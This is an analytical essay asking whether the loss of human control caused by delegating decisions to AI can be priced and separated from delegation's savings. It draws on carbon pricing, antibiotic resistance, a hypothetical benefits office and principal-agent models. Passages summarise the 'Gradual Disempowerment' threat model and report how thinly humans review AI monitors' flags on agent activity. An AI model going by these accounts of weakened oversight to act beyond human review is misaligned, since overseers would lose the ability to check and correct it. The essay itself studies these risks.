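# Why the loss of human control cannot simply be priced apart from the benefits of delegating to AI

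## How carbon pricing separates warming from energy, and why AI delegation may differ

Delegation to AI means handing an AI system a task or decision that people would otherwise carry out themselves. It saves money and effort, but it can also reduce people's control, meaning their practical ability to steer, contest and reverse decisions, individually or through institutions. Some of that loss is an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the delegation. An externality is a harm or benefit that an action's price leaves out and that falls on people other than those who chose the action. Economists' standard remedy for harmful externalities is a corrective tax, and the best-known example is the carbon price. Whether this remedy would work for AI depends largely on whether people can lose less control while keeping most of the savings from delegation.

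### Externalities and corrective taxes

A corrective tax on an activity is a tax per unit equal to the marginal external harm, which is the harm that one more unit does to others. The tax is meant to make whoever chooses the activity take that harm into account. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920.

Take a dye works beside a river. It can make up to five batches a day, and the profit on successive batches is $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Each batch releases waste that costs the fishing boats downstream $50. Left alone, the owner makes all five batches and earns $300 while the boats lose $250, so the two together are only $50 better off than if the works stood idle. With a tax of $50 a batch, the fourth and fifth batches no longer pay. The owner stops at three, and the joint gain rises to $90, which is $240 of profit less $150 of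 harm. (The tax itself moves money from the owner to the treasury and so drops out of the sum.)

Now suppose the owner can buy a filter that costs $15 a batch and catches four-fifths of the waste, leaving $10 of harm. If the tax falls on the waste rather than the dye, the owner can pay $25 a batch for the filter and the remaining tax, instead of $50. Four batches are now worth making. The joint gain is $180, twice what the tax achieved without the filter, and the river is much cleaner even though the works makes more dye. Economists call this abatement, which means reducing the harm per unit of benefit rather than giving up some of the benefit. A tax on dye would have given the owner no reason to buy the filter, because the tax would have been $50 a batch with or without it.

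The tax improved matters in both cases. But where no filter exists, it can work only by making dye scarcer.

### Why a carbon price need not ration energy

Carbon dioxide has something like a filter, or rather several. An identity shows where they sit:

emissions = energy services × energy per service × carbon per unit of energy

Energy services are what people want energy for, such as warm rooms, journeys and steel. Energy per service falls when a house has better insulation or a factory has a better boiler. Carbon per unit of energy falls when wind or nuclear power replaces coal. The equation is true by definition, so it does not predict behaviour, but it shows that a carbon price can affect emissions in three ways. A household facing the price may turn the thermostat down a degree, insulate the roof, or buy its heat from a cleaner source, and the government does not need to know in advance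 which is cheapest.

Because the factors multiply, smaller cuts in each can combine into a large cut in emissions. If people cut energy services by 5%, energy per service by 20% and carbon per unit of energy by half, emissions fall to 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38 of what they were, a cut of 62%. To get the same cut through energy services alone, people would have to give up 62% of their heating, travel and steel. If carbon per unit of energy reached zero, emissions would be zero however much energy people used.

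In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied whether French manufacturers responded this way to the European Union's emissions trading system. Unlike a tax, the system caps total emissions from more than 12,000 power and manufacturing plants and makes each plant surrender a permit for every tonne it emits. Plants can buy and sell permits, which puts a price on each tonne. Between 2005 and 2012 that price ranged from almost nothing to more than €30. The researchers used records of 4,201 firms, 252 of them in the system, matched the regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, and compared how each group's emissions changed from 2000 onwards. They found no significant difference between the two groups' emissions paths before the system began.

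After it began, regulated firms cut emissions by 14% relative to their matches in 2005–07 and by 16% in 2008–12. The study detected no fall in employment or in output, measured as value added, but the margins of error are wide. For 2005–07, they include a drop in value added of almost a fifth. However, the estimated effect on value added for 2008–12 is positive, and carbon emitted per euro of value added fell by about 17% in those years, so firms probably did not cut emissions simply by producing less.

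Colmer and colleagues also used the records to examine how the firms cut their emissions. The firms had spent more on cleaner production equipment, such as more efficient boilers. They had not simply switched fuels, since neither the share of natural gas in their emissions nor the share of bought electricity in their energy use changed detectably. In terms of the identity, most of the reduction came through energy per service. The firms do not seem to have moved their emissions abroad either. The researchers estimate that higher imports could explain at most a tenth of the fall in carbon intensity in 2008–12.

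This is good evidence, but it covers only manufacturing in one country and ends in 2012. When the researchers imposed a much stricter match, which kept almost half the firms, the effects were no longer statistically significant. Studies elsewhere found reductions in Norway but none in Germany. Whole economies also take time to respond. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats, 2025) estimates from data on 121 countries that a carbon tax higher by $10 a tonne lowers emissions per person by 1.3% in the short run and 4.6% in the long run. That gap is roughly what one would expect if much of the response has to wait for old equipment to wear out.

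A carbon price separates warming from energy only as far as engineers have found other ways to supply the energy, and it cannot create those alternatives at will. Simulations in the OECD's *Estimating the CO2 emission and revenue effects of carbon pricing* suggest that even a price of about €1,000 a tonne by the late 2030s would not be enough to meet net-zero targets unless clean energy also became much easier to substitute for fossil fuel.

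### The claim that delegation has no clean substitute

One can likewise write the loss of control as the amount of work delegated times the control lost per unit of work. A tax on lost control could in principle reduce either factor. The inseparability claim is that the tax would hardly change the control lost per unit of work.

The strongest version of the claim is that delegating to AI saves money by removing the same human attention that keeps people in control of decisions. The savings come from nobody having to read the file, weigh the case and answer for the result. But people who do this work also notice when a rule has absurd effects, bend it in a hard case, or refuse to apply it at all. Bringing them back to do the work properly brings back the expense, while having them do it cursorily keeps both the expense and the control low. Carbon dioxide from a power station is different because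 nobody wants it, so an engineer can remove it without taking anything from the customer.

People have influence partly because firms and states need their work, taxes or cooperation. This report calls that part of their influence leverage. A government that needs soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep them tolerably willing, and an employer who needs skilled staff has to listen when they object. An AI system that did the work flawlessly and obeyed every instruction would still make the people it replaced less necessary, so better design of a single system would not obviously prevent this loss of leverage as well.

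*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest statement of this second point. It warns that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states through many small delegations, without a sudden takeover. Its argument has six steps.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which broadly deliver what people want. Nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees that they will go on doing so.
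2. Two things keep them in line. One is deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have done.
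5. The systems depend on one another, so that trouble in one spreads. Economic power, for instance, can buy favourable regulation, which brings more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure even their own subsistence. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

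The argument rests mostly on the second step's distinction between explicit control and influence that comes from being needed. People exercise explicit control knowingly, through votes, boycotts, strikes and purchases. Influence that comes from being needed is harder to see. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Shops reliably offer it because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody wants their labour. No one set up this arrangement to protect coffee drinkers, and no one votes on it, but it keeps farmers, shippers and cafés attentive to what people like to drink.

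The argument holds even if no AI system seeks power and no firm wants a disempowered public. A firm that replaces a hundred employees keeps the whole saving, but the loss of leverage is an externality, spread thinly over everyone who lives by selling labour, most of whom have no dealings with the firm. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Some of the damage can occur before a skill is automated, because people who expect its automation soon have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it.

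The fourth and fifth steps describe familiar things, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape both policy and public attitudes. The third step is more open to doubt. For evidence that states grow less responsive as they need their citizens less, Kulveit and colleagues point mainly to history. They argue that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated armies, and that countries living on oil revenue can ignore their populations. These cases are suggestive, but they are not measurements of what AI does. They also note that the influence people have from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen its absence.

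Explicit control, such as the vote, can outlast a person's economic usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little that the state depends on, yet governments court them. But those states still depend on workers, who expect to grow old themselves, so the security of this minority is poor evidence about a state that needed hardly anyone. It is unclear whether votes would still protect people there, or how large the harm would be.

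The sixth step is the most speculative because it requires all the others to hold and every attempt at correction to fail. Someone can appraise a particular delegation without relying on this step. For example, a town that can no longer question how its benefits office makes decisions has lost something even if civilisation is not in danger.

Kulveit and colleagues write that limits on AI influence will "often involve sacrificing potential value". The word "often" leaves room for exceptions, so this is not a claim of strict inseparability. One of their open research questions is how to tell AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. If people can draw that line in practice, some of the harm is separable by redesign, meaning that a different arrangement would reduce it while keeping most of the benefit. This needs to be tested case by case.

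### Ten million shopping assistants

Consumer choice is one of the explicit controls in the second step, and many consumers have begun to delegate it since the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel for its user. Within six weeks, people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million of these agents, according to the company's earnings call, as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of adopters used theirs daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

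OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots first required a $100-a-month subscription, and that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to customers paying $20 a month.

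OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" and also assures users that they remain in control. Both statements can be true, depending on what one means by control. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In this transaction, the user gains $300 with a tap on a screen and keeps a veto, which counts against the view that delegation always reduces control in proportion to what it saves.

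The harder problem arises before the person approves anything. Someone who compares twenty televisions decides which differences matter, and sellers have to compete for their attention. When that person instead approves a single proposal, they leave the comparing to the agent, which is the labour the agent saves. Sellers then have reason to try to influence the agent and the company that runs it. Osmonbekov notes that Muse gives Meta greater influence over which sellers people discover. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it has a financial interest in the agent's choices.

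Some of the loss would fall on third parties. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents, and its finance chief expects the market to move away from agents that navigate websites as people do. If shops then neglected the pages people read, those who never adopted an agent would find it harder to shop for themselves. This is conjecture. No reports so far show that Muse's users buy things that suit them less well, and anyone can still close the app and go to a shop.

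### A benefits office

A public benefits office that decides 100,000 claims a year is a better example for arithmetic than shopping agents, where the saving is mostly convenience and the stakes of any one purchase are small. Suppose a decision costs $50 when a human official makes it and $5 when an AI system does. All these figures are invented. The office would spend $5 million a year on decisions by officials or $500,000 on decisions by the AI system, so full delegation would save $4.5 million a year, or $45 a claim.

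Suppose the AI system makes no more mistakes than the officials did, so that the question of control stays separate from the question of quality. The system may well have other merits, such as cutting claimants' waits from weeks to days, giving the same answer to people in the same circumstances, and applying rule changes overnight. Kulveit and colleagues include such gains in consistency and speed among their reasons for expecting states to automate their administration.

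The office's losses are harder to price. Officials apply rules with some discretion. One of them may see that a form confuses people with poor eyesight, or that a new regulation cuts off a group nobody meant to exclude, and may tell a superior or a journalist. If a minister orders the office to obstruct claims from an unpopular district, officials can stall or refuse. They can also take bribes, favour their friends and lose files. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, if their operators control them successfully, neither engage in corruption nor challenge authority out of personal conviction. A government that replaces its officials with such systems therefore loses the resistance along with the corruption, although the public would like to lose only the corruption.

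Three decisions depend on how far the loss of control can be separated from the saving. The ministry that runs the office has to weigh a saving of $4.5 million a year against a loss that appears in no budget. A treasury considering a corrective tax on AI decisions would need to know whether the office would respond by delegating in a way that keeps more control, much as the dye works fitted its filter, or only by delegating fewer claims. A legislature might require officials to keep deciding some number or class of claims, whatever the cost. It would then have to say which claims, and why the control this preserves is worth $45 per claim.

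## Testing whether a harm can be separated from a benefit

How much money the benefits office can save while keeping control depends partly on the facts and partly on what people count as the benefit. Someone appraising the delegation can begin by describing the benefit as the person who enjoys it would. They can then hold the act fixed and ask whether any change elsewhere in the world would remove the harm. Finally, they can ask whether the ratio of harm to benefit can change, and what would have to be given up to change it. It is useful to try these questions on coal power and antibiotics first, because people understand both better than they understand AI and the answers for the two differ.

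### Naming the benefit

Burning coal always makes carbon dioxide, because burning carbon joins it to oxygen. Fully burning 12 tonnes of carbon yields 44 tonnes of the gas. If the benefit is defined as "burning coal", the harm cannot be separated from it. But hardly anyone wants coal burnt for its own sake. A family switches on a lamp to see, and electricity from a wind farm serves just as well.

A benefit has more substitutes when it is described more broadly. Burning coal has none, generating electricity has several, and lighting a room has those plus better bulbs and larger windows. But almost any harm looks separable from a benefit that is described too broadly. If the benefit is "a pleasant evening", for example, the family could have it without any light. A reasonable check is whether the people concerned would accept the substitute at the same price. If they would want compensation,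 that compensation is part of the cost of separating the harm.

Whether a patient needs an antibiotic to get well depends on the cause of the illness. If a virus is causing a sore throat, an antibiotic won't help, and the doctor gives up little by withholding it except some protection against a wrong diagnosis. If a patient has bacteria in the blood, getting well requires killing the bacteria, and few things other than an antibiotic will do that.

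Not having to decide is the benefit of AI that is hard to separate from the loss of control, because whoever gets it has by definition left the decision to something else. A shopper who hates comparing televisions wants this benefit, and an official with eighty files may want it too. A claimant who wants a correct decision by Friday need not care who makes it, and the office might provide one by hiring staff, simplifying the rules or having an AI system prepare each file for an official. The ministry wants its $4.5 million, so hiring staff would not help it. An appraiser therefore has to identify whose benefit is at stake before judging whether it can be separated from the harm.

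A definition of delegation can also rule out separating the harm from the benefit before anyone has tested whether it is possible. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the word "delegation" for cases in which someone bases a consequential decision on an AI system's output with limited checking, limited comparison with alternatives or less deliberation. Delegation in this sense always involves some loss of scrutiny. The definition helps them distinguish real reliance from merely looking something up, but it cannot show that the benefits require the loss. One benefit they list is expert advice for people who cannot afford a professional. A tenant who has an AI system read a lease, and then reads the two clauses it flagged, gets much of that benefit and still does some checking. If the tenant could never have paid a lawyer, using the AI system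 does not replace a lawyer's scrutiny.

### Telling an effect from the act itself

Delegating a decision and losing control of it might seem to be the same act. Philosophers have studied when two descriptions refer to one act. In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man works a pump handle to send poisoned water to a house. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the household's supply and poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* explains, Donald Davidson took the same view of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby unknowingly alerts a burglar.

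However, these examples also show that calling two things the same act settles little about whether they can be separated. An act can be described by its consequences. The light alerted the burglar, so the person who turned it on did too. Likewise, the owner of a dye works fouls the river by running the works, but that does not mean a filter is impossible.

A more useful test is whether the same act could have happened without the result. If the burglar had stayed at home, the same flick of the switch would have alerted nobody, so the alerting was an effect. But if a man sells his house, no change in the neighbours, the market or the law of inheritance would leave him still owning it, because his ceasing to own the house is the sale itself, described from his side.

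Some philosophers argue that the pumping and the poisoning are two actions because they are different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the difficulties on both sides, but the argument here does not depend on which side is right. Even if selling the house and ceasing to own it are two things, the owner still cannot sell it without ceasing to own it.

Burning coal in a power station always produces carbon dioxide. But the operator could capture the gas and pump it into deep rock. The same fire would then warm the planet much less, so the warming is a separable effect of burning coal.

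Antibiotics are a harder case because part of the harm seems to be the cure itself, described differently. Suppose an infection consists of a million bacteria, 100 of which resist the drug. The drug kills 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000, so the resistant share rises from one in 10,000 to one in 11. This takes no further process, because killing most of one group is the same event as raising the other group's share. But the higher share injures no one unless the resistant survivors multiply and later make someone ill. If the patient's immune system kills all 1,100 survivors, the drug has still killed just as many bacteria and no one is worse off.

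If an AI system decides all 100,000 of the office's claims, officials do not decide them, and no reform elsewhere can change that. The ministry also needs fewer officials, because the wages it saves are the ones it would have paid them. These two losses are inseparable from the benefit, like the seller's loss of his house. A claimant's inability to get a refusal overturned is separable, because a legislature could set up an appeal panel while the system went on deciding claims as before. Any loss of public influence over a government that employs fewer clerks is also separable, because it depends on elections, courts and what else the government needs from people.

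Even when a loss is an effect of an act rather than part of it, people may be unable to prevent it, because the change that would remove it costs too much or nobody knows how to make it. Whether the loss counts as an effect also depends on how the act is described. If the act is described as "an AI system decides and nobody may appeal", the lack of appeal becomes part of the act. Including only what the benefit requires in the description avoids this, which is one reason to describe the benefit first.

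### Fixed and variable proportions

Economists call it joint production when one process yields two or more products. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the examples of beef and hides, and wheat and straw. The proportions are fixed if producers cannot change the ratio between the products, and variable if they can. Marshall thought truly fixed proportions were rare. When foreign wool came into England, farmers bred sheep that put on good meat early, even though the wool got worse. He expected that if straw lost all its value, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk.

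Marshall allowed for one exception. When a by-product is worthless and costs nothing to remove, nobody has a reason to change how much of it is produced. The exception fits an untaxed pollutant well, though Marshall did not have pollution in mind. The ratio of pollutant to useful product may never have changed because nobody has had a reason to change it. Lost control is often a by-product of this kind, since a firm that delegates seldom has to compensate other people for the control they lose. The amount of control lost per dollar saved in today's delegations is therefore weak evidence of how small that loss could be.

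In *Joint Production and Responsibility in Ecological Economics*, Baumgärtner, Faber and Schiller trace environmental problems to the fact that one activity necessarily produces several effects. Even then, the amount of each effect can vary. For example, raising sheep for mutton always produces some wool, but English farmers changed how much.

Marshall costed one joint product by changing the proportions slightly and seeing how the total expense changed. One can cost the reduction of a harm similarly, by dividing the extra expense by the harm it prevents. The filter at the dye works costs $15 a batch and prevents $40 of harm, or 37.5 cents for each dollar of harm prevented. This figure usually varies with the amount of harm prevented, because the first reductions are cheaper than later ones. A coal-fired station that turns 45% of the coal's heat into electricity emits 27% less carbon dioxide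 per kilowatt-hour than one that turns 33% of it. Capturing the gas cuts emissions much further, but the capture equipment uses some of the electricity.

(Davis and Whinston used "separable" in another sense, for an externality that leaves the cost of the victim's own next unit unchanged, as road congestion does not. Their sense matters for setting a tax.)

### How much resistance comes with a cure

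Killing susceptible bacteria both cures the patient and favours resistant bacteria, but the ratio of harm to benefit is not fixed, because an antibiotic also reaches bacteria that have nothing to do with the illness. A drug for a chest infection travels through the body to the gut, skin and mouth, where trillions of bacteria live. Most do no harm there, but some can cause serious infections if they get into the blood or urinary tract.

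*Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance* (Morley, Woods and Read, 2019) reports a US estimate of how often this happens. *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which lives in many people's guts without causing illness but can cause dangerous infections elsewhere, receives over 90% of its exposure to antibiotics while doctors are treating something else. That exposure favours resistant *Klebsiella* and does nothing to cure a *Klebsiella* infection. By contrast, the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea receives about 85% of its exposure to cephalosporins, a common family of antibiotics, when doctors are treating gonorrhoea. *Frequency of bystander exposure to antibiotics for enteropathogenic bacteria among young children*, a study in low-resource settings, found a pattern like that of *Klebsiella*. Almost all the exposure of harmful gut bacteria came while the children carried them without symptoms,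 and the largest part came from treatment for respiratory infections.

Antibiotics can promote resistance even at concentrations too low to treat anyone. In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011) grew resistant and susceptible bacteria together in the laboratory. For three antibiotics, the resistant bacteria outcompeted the susceptible ones at concentrations far below those that stop susceptible bacteria from growing, in some cases several hundred times lower.

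Doctors can change the ratio of harm to benefit by choosing a different drug for each patient. Stracy, Snitser and colleagues analysed 140,349 urinary infections that doctors in Israel had treated with a single antibiotic (*Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, 2022). Even when the drug suited the infection, 9.2% of patients had another infection within four weeks, and in over 30% of all such recurrences the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. To find out how the infections became resistant, the researchers sequenced bacteria from 510 patients. Among the *E. coli* infections they examined, they found none in which the original strain had mutated to become resistant. In 93% of the cases that gained resistance, a different strain had replaced the original, probably from the patient's own body.

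This matters for separability because a patient's earlier infections partly indicate which resistant strains they carry. Stracy and colleagues trained a model on such histories and used it to reassign drugs among patients, keeping the total use of each drug the same. They estimate that this would have cut the risk of resistance emerging after treatment by 48%. With a free choice among suitable drugs, they estimate a 70% cut for urinary infections. These estimates come from past records, and a trial in which doctors followed the recommendations could give different results. But if they are roughly right, the same quantity of the same drugs can treat as many people with about half as much resistance emerging after treatment.

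A more direct method is to keep the drug away from bystander bacteria in the gut. Doctors give daptomycin, an antibiotic for serious bloodstream infections, into a vein, but 5–10% of each dose ends up in the gut. In *An adjunctive therapy administered with an antibiotic prevents enrichment of antibiotic-resistant clones* (2020), Morley, Kinnear and colleagues injected mice with daptomycin and fed some of them cholestyramine, an existing medicine that binds the drug in the gut. The mice fed cholestyramine shed up to 80 times fewer resistant bacteria. *Antibiotic-induced gut microbiome dysbiosis*, a 2026 review, describes ribaxamase, an enzyme taken by mouth that breaks down certain antibiotics in the gut. It slowed the spread of resistance genes in pigs, and in people it reduced a dangerous gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

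The daptomycin method works because the infection is in one place and the bacteria that spread to other patients are in another. Like the dye works' filter, it cannot separate a harm from a benefit when both arise in the same place. With gonorrhoea, for example, the bacteria causing the illness are also the ones that spread.

The evidence for shorter antibiotic courses is mixed, even though they should be the simplest improvement. Mo, Oonsivilai and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of reducing antibiotic treatment duration for antimicrobial resistance in hospital settings*, found 206 randomised trials of treatment length, but only five had the data needed to estimate the effect on resistance. Pooling those five, they estimate that each extra day of treatment adds 7 percentage points to a patient's risk of carrying resistant bacteria, with an 80% interval from 3 to 11. In one of the five,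 patients on the shorter course did worse. The paper's simulations also suggest that shortening a course can increase resistance when the drug still suppresses the resistant strain.

Later trials have compared 7 days of treatment with 14 for bacteria in the blood. *Antimicrobial treatment for 7 versus 14 days in patients with bacteremia* (2025) pooled them and found that 13.3% of patients on the short course died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% on the long one. So patients seem to lose nothing by taking half as much of the drug. But resistance emerged about as often in the short-course group (2.4%) as in the long-course group (2.3%). Armstrong, Kulikova and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Antibiotic Duration on Gut Microbiome Composition and Antimicrobial Resistance*, looked for resistance genes in the guts of patients from the largest of these trials and found no difference between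 the groups. Their main comparison included only 41 of the 125 patients they had calculated they needed, so they could easily have missed one. They also suggest that most of the disturbance to the gut may come early in treatment, or even before it. If so, the second week does little further damage, and cutting it prevents less resistance than one would expect from halving the treatment.

Halving an activity does not necessarily halve its harm, even when all of the benefit remains. For example, if an office loses its experienced staff in the first year of automation, sending fewer claims to the AI system in the second year will not bring them back.

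### Cement and flying

Carbon emissions are harder to separate from the benefits of production than the examples of lamps and wind farms suggest. To make cement, a manufacturer heats limestone until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide. Every 100 tonnes of pure limestone yield 56 tonnes of lime and 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, even if wind power heats the kiln. Lime made this way always comes with carbon dioxide, just as not having to decide always comes with leaving the decision to something else.

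Flying is hard to separate from its emissions because an aircraft has to lift its own energy supply, and a kilogram of jet fuel holds dozens of times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Airlines could burn fuel made from captured carbon dioxide and clean electricity, but it costs several times as much as kerosene. Video calls can replace some business trips, but they don't replace visits to family.

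These cases weaken the contrast between carbon and AI, though they do not remove it. Builders need walls that stand up, not lime in particular, so manufacturers can use less lime per tonne of cement by mixing in ground slag or clay. They can also capture the carbon dioxide as it leaves the kiln. These measures are expensive or limited, but engineers keep adding to them. In 1900, electric light without coal would have seemed unlikely for a town with no river to dam. A finding that a harm is inseparable from a benefit therefore applies to a particular use at a particular time, not to carbon or delegation as a whole. Loss of control may be as easy to avoid when an AI system translates a menu as carbon emissions are when lighting a room. It may be harder to avoid when the system decides benefit claims, as emissions are when making cement.

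### What can vary at the benefits office

The proportions can differ between losses within a single delegation, as the office's figures and a few more invented ones show. Suppose any claimant can have an official decide the claim afresh, and 4% ask for this. The extra 4,000 decisions cost $200,000, which reduces the saving from $4.5 million to $4.3 million. The office gives up less than a twentieth of its saving, and every claimant can contest the result before a person.

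Now suppose that a new rule wrongly excludes one claimant in 1,000, or 100 people a year. When officials decided every claim, one of them might have noticed the error. If officials still decide one claim in ten, chosen at random, the office gives up $450,000, a tenth of the saving, and the officials can expect to see about ten of those 100 people. The chance that they see none is about one in 40,000. If they recognise the error when they see it, the office has kept most of its ability to discover a bad rule while giving up only a small part of the saving.

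This only works if the officials actually make the decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that when pressure or caseloads are high, a person who formally supervises an AI system may end up endorsing whatever it recommends. They argue that what matters is whether that person has the time, information and incentives to disagree. Finding out how people in that position behave requires experiments rather than calculation.

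Officials could also have bent the rule for those 100 people. If officials decide only one claim in ten, they can do this for about ten people, and the other ninety get the rule as written. Some of the ninety may appeal, but others will not know that they have grounds to. The office cannot identify the 100 in advance, because nobody has yet noticed that the rule is wrong. To give each of them an official who might make an exception from the start, the office would have to let officials decide every claim, and it would lose the whole $4.5 million.

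So saving the money and losing that kind of discretion are roughly the same act. Having officials stop deciding the claims and needing fewer officials are strictly the same act. But the savings can be separated from the loss of appeals and of the ability to notice bad rules, because the office could keep most of both for less than a sixth of what it saves.

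## Identifying what control is given up, and by whom

A ministry that lets an AI system decide benefit claims gives up those decisions. It may also lose the ability to tell whether they are right and to take the work back, and the public may lose some of its control over the ministry. These losses fall on different people. The ministry has reason to weigh its own losses but little reason to weigh those of claimants or voters, which are the only externalities. An appraiser therefore has to identify who bears each loss.

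### Four losses

When a decision is delegated to AI, whoever used to make it loses the power to decide. At the benefits office, that is the ministry, which chose to delegate. Claimants never had the power to decide their own claims. Someone who lets an agent pick a television also chooses to give up a decision that was theirs to make, though they may regret it.

The ministry needs to be able to check decisions to supervise the system, and claimants need to be able to check them to contest a refusal. A claimant who learns only that the system found her ineligible cannot say what it got wrong, but if she learns that it counted $900 in earnings for March, she can produce her payslip to correct the figure. The ministry may lose its own ability to check without noticing, because an official still signs off each batch of decisions, even if that official sees only a list of names and an approval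 button. By the test in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), the approval is genuine only if the official can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation.

People can give up most of the checking of AI work while still making the final decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far AI companies have handed their own research to AI agents, tracking work, review and decisions separately. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code being added to the codebase of Anthropic, its developer. AI monitors there flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most one in a million of all such records. Because the 50 are not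 a random sample, they probably include a larger share of the problems than that proportion suggests. Senior staff still decide whether to release a model, but AI agents filter and summarise much of what those staff know about it.

The capacity to take a function back consists of the skills, staff, records and legal powers that people would need to perform it themselves. Suppose a ministry once employed 100 officials who each decided 1,000 claims a year. If it has let them all go and needs nine months to hire and train replacements, about 75,000 claims will arrive before the new staff are ready. Those claimants must wait or accept decisions from a system that the ministry no longer trusts. The loss of this capacity falls partly on the ministry and partly on people who had no say in the choice to delegate, including a later government that inherits the ministry and the voters who elected that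 government to change things.

The most widely shared loss is leverage, which people have because they are needed. When 100 officials decide every claim, a strike stops about 1,900 decisions a week, and a minister has to listen. If officials decide one claim in ten, a strike stops about 190. The officials lose the most leverage. How much the rest of the public loses depends on how many other offices and firms also delegate, so nobody can work it out from the benefits office's accounts alone.

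### Formal and real authority

People who keep the right to decide can still lose control of what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

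Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager. They can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that neither party would pick one at random. Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where the fraction α is close to 1 when their interests nearly agree.

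Suppose the principal keeps the final say. If she is informed, she picks her own best project, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because on average it beats doing nothing and she has no better idea. He then has real authority, although the formal authority is hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

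E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

If she gives the agent the final say, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed. He takes up her suggestion only when she is informed and he is not. She can then expect

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

Suppose the principal's best project is worth 100 and the agent's favourite is worth 70. She is informed 50% of the time. The agent is informed 40% of the time if she keeps the final say, and 80% of the time if he has it.

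| | She keeps the final say | He has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choice goes ahead (worth 100) | 50% | 10% |
| His choice goes ahead (worth 70) | 20% | 80% |
| Nothing happens | 30% | 10% |
| What she can expect | 64 | 66 |

Giving up most of her control raises her expected payoff by 2, the net result of two larger effects. The agent's extra effort adds 14, since he more often finds a project when she has not. Losing her veto takes away 12, because in the 40% of cases where both are informed she now gets 70 instead of 100. If he had worked equally hard under her veto, she could have expected 78.

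The agent works harder because his findings count more often. While the principal has the final say, his research does him no good whenever she is informed too, because she overrules him. Aghion and Tirole also show that the principal investigates less once she has given up the final say, since she will seldom get to use what she learns. So a principal who gives up the decision also tends to lose some of her ability to check. The example holds her probability of being informed at 0.5. If it fell below 0.4, giving up the final say would leave her worse off, unless the effort she saved made up the difference.

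The 70 is an average, and it can hide how little control she has left. Suppose the agent's favourite project is also hers 70% of the time and worthless to her otherwise. Her best project then goes ahead in 66% of cases if he has the final say and 64% if she does. Giving him the final say gets her what she wants slightly more often, but she chooses it herself far less often. It also leaves her more exposed if their interests diverge. If α fell to 0.5 and nothing else changed, her expectation would drop from 64 to 60 if she had the final say and from 66 to 50 if he did.

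### What a veto over an AI system costs

An AI system does not read claims less carefully because an official might overrule it. If the agent in the example were an AI system, it would be informed with probability 0.8 whether or not the principal could overrule it, so the principal should keep the final say and collect 78. The company that built the system might invest less in it if customers kept overruling it, but one benefits office would have little effect on that decision. Overruling may improve the system if someone uses the officials' corrections to adjust it.

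With AI, the trade-off arises because people need time to use a veto. A principal who keeps the final say but never investigates can expect 0.8 × 70 = 56, the same as if she gave the final say away and never investigated. The other 22 comes entirely from the time she spends investigating. Likewise, the ministry can keep the right to overrule all 100,000 decisions at no cost. But if officials learn enough about every claim to use that right, their time could use up much of the $45 per claim that delegation saves.

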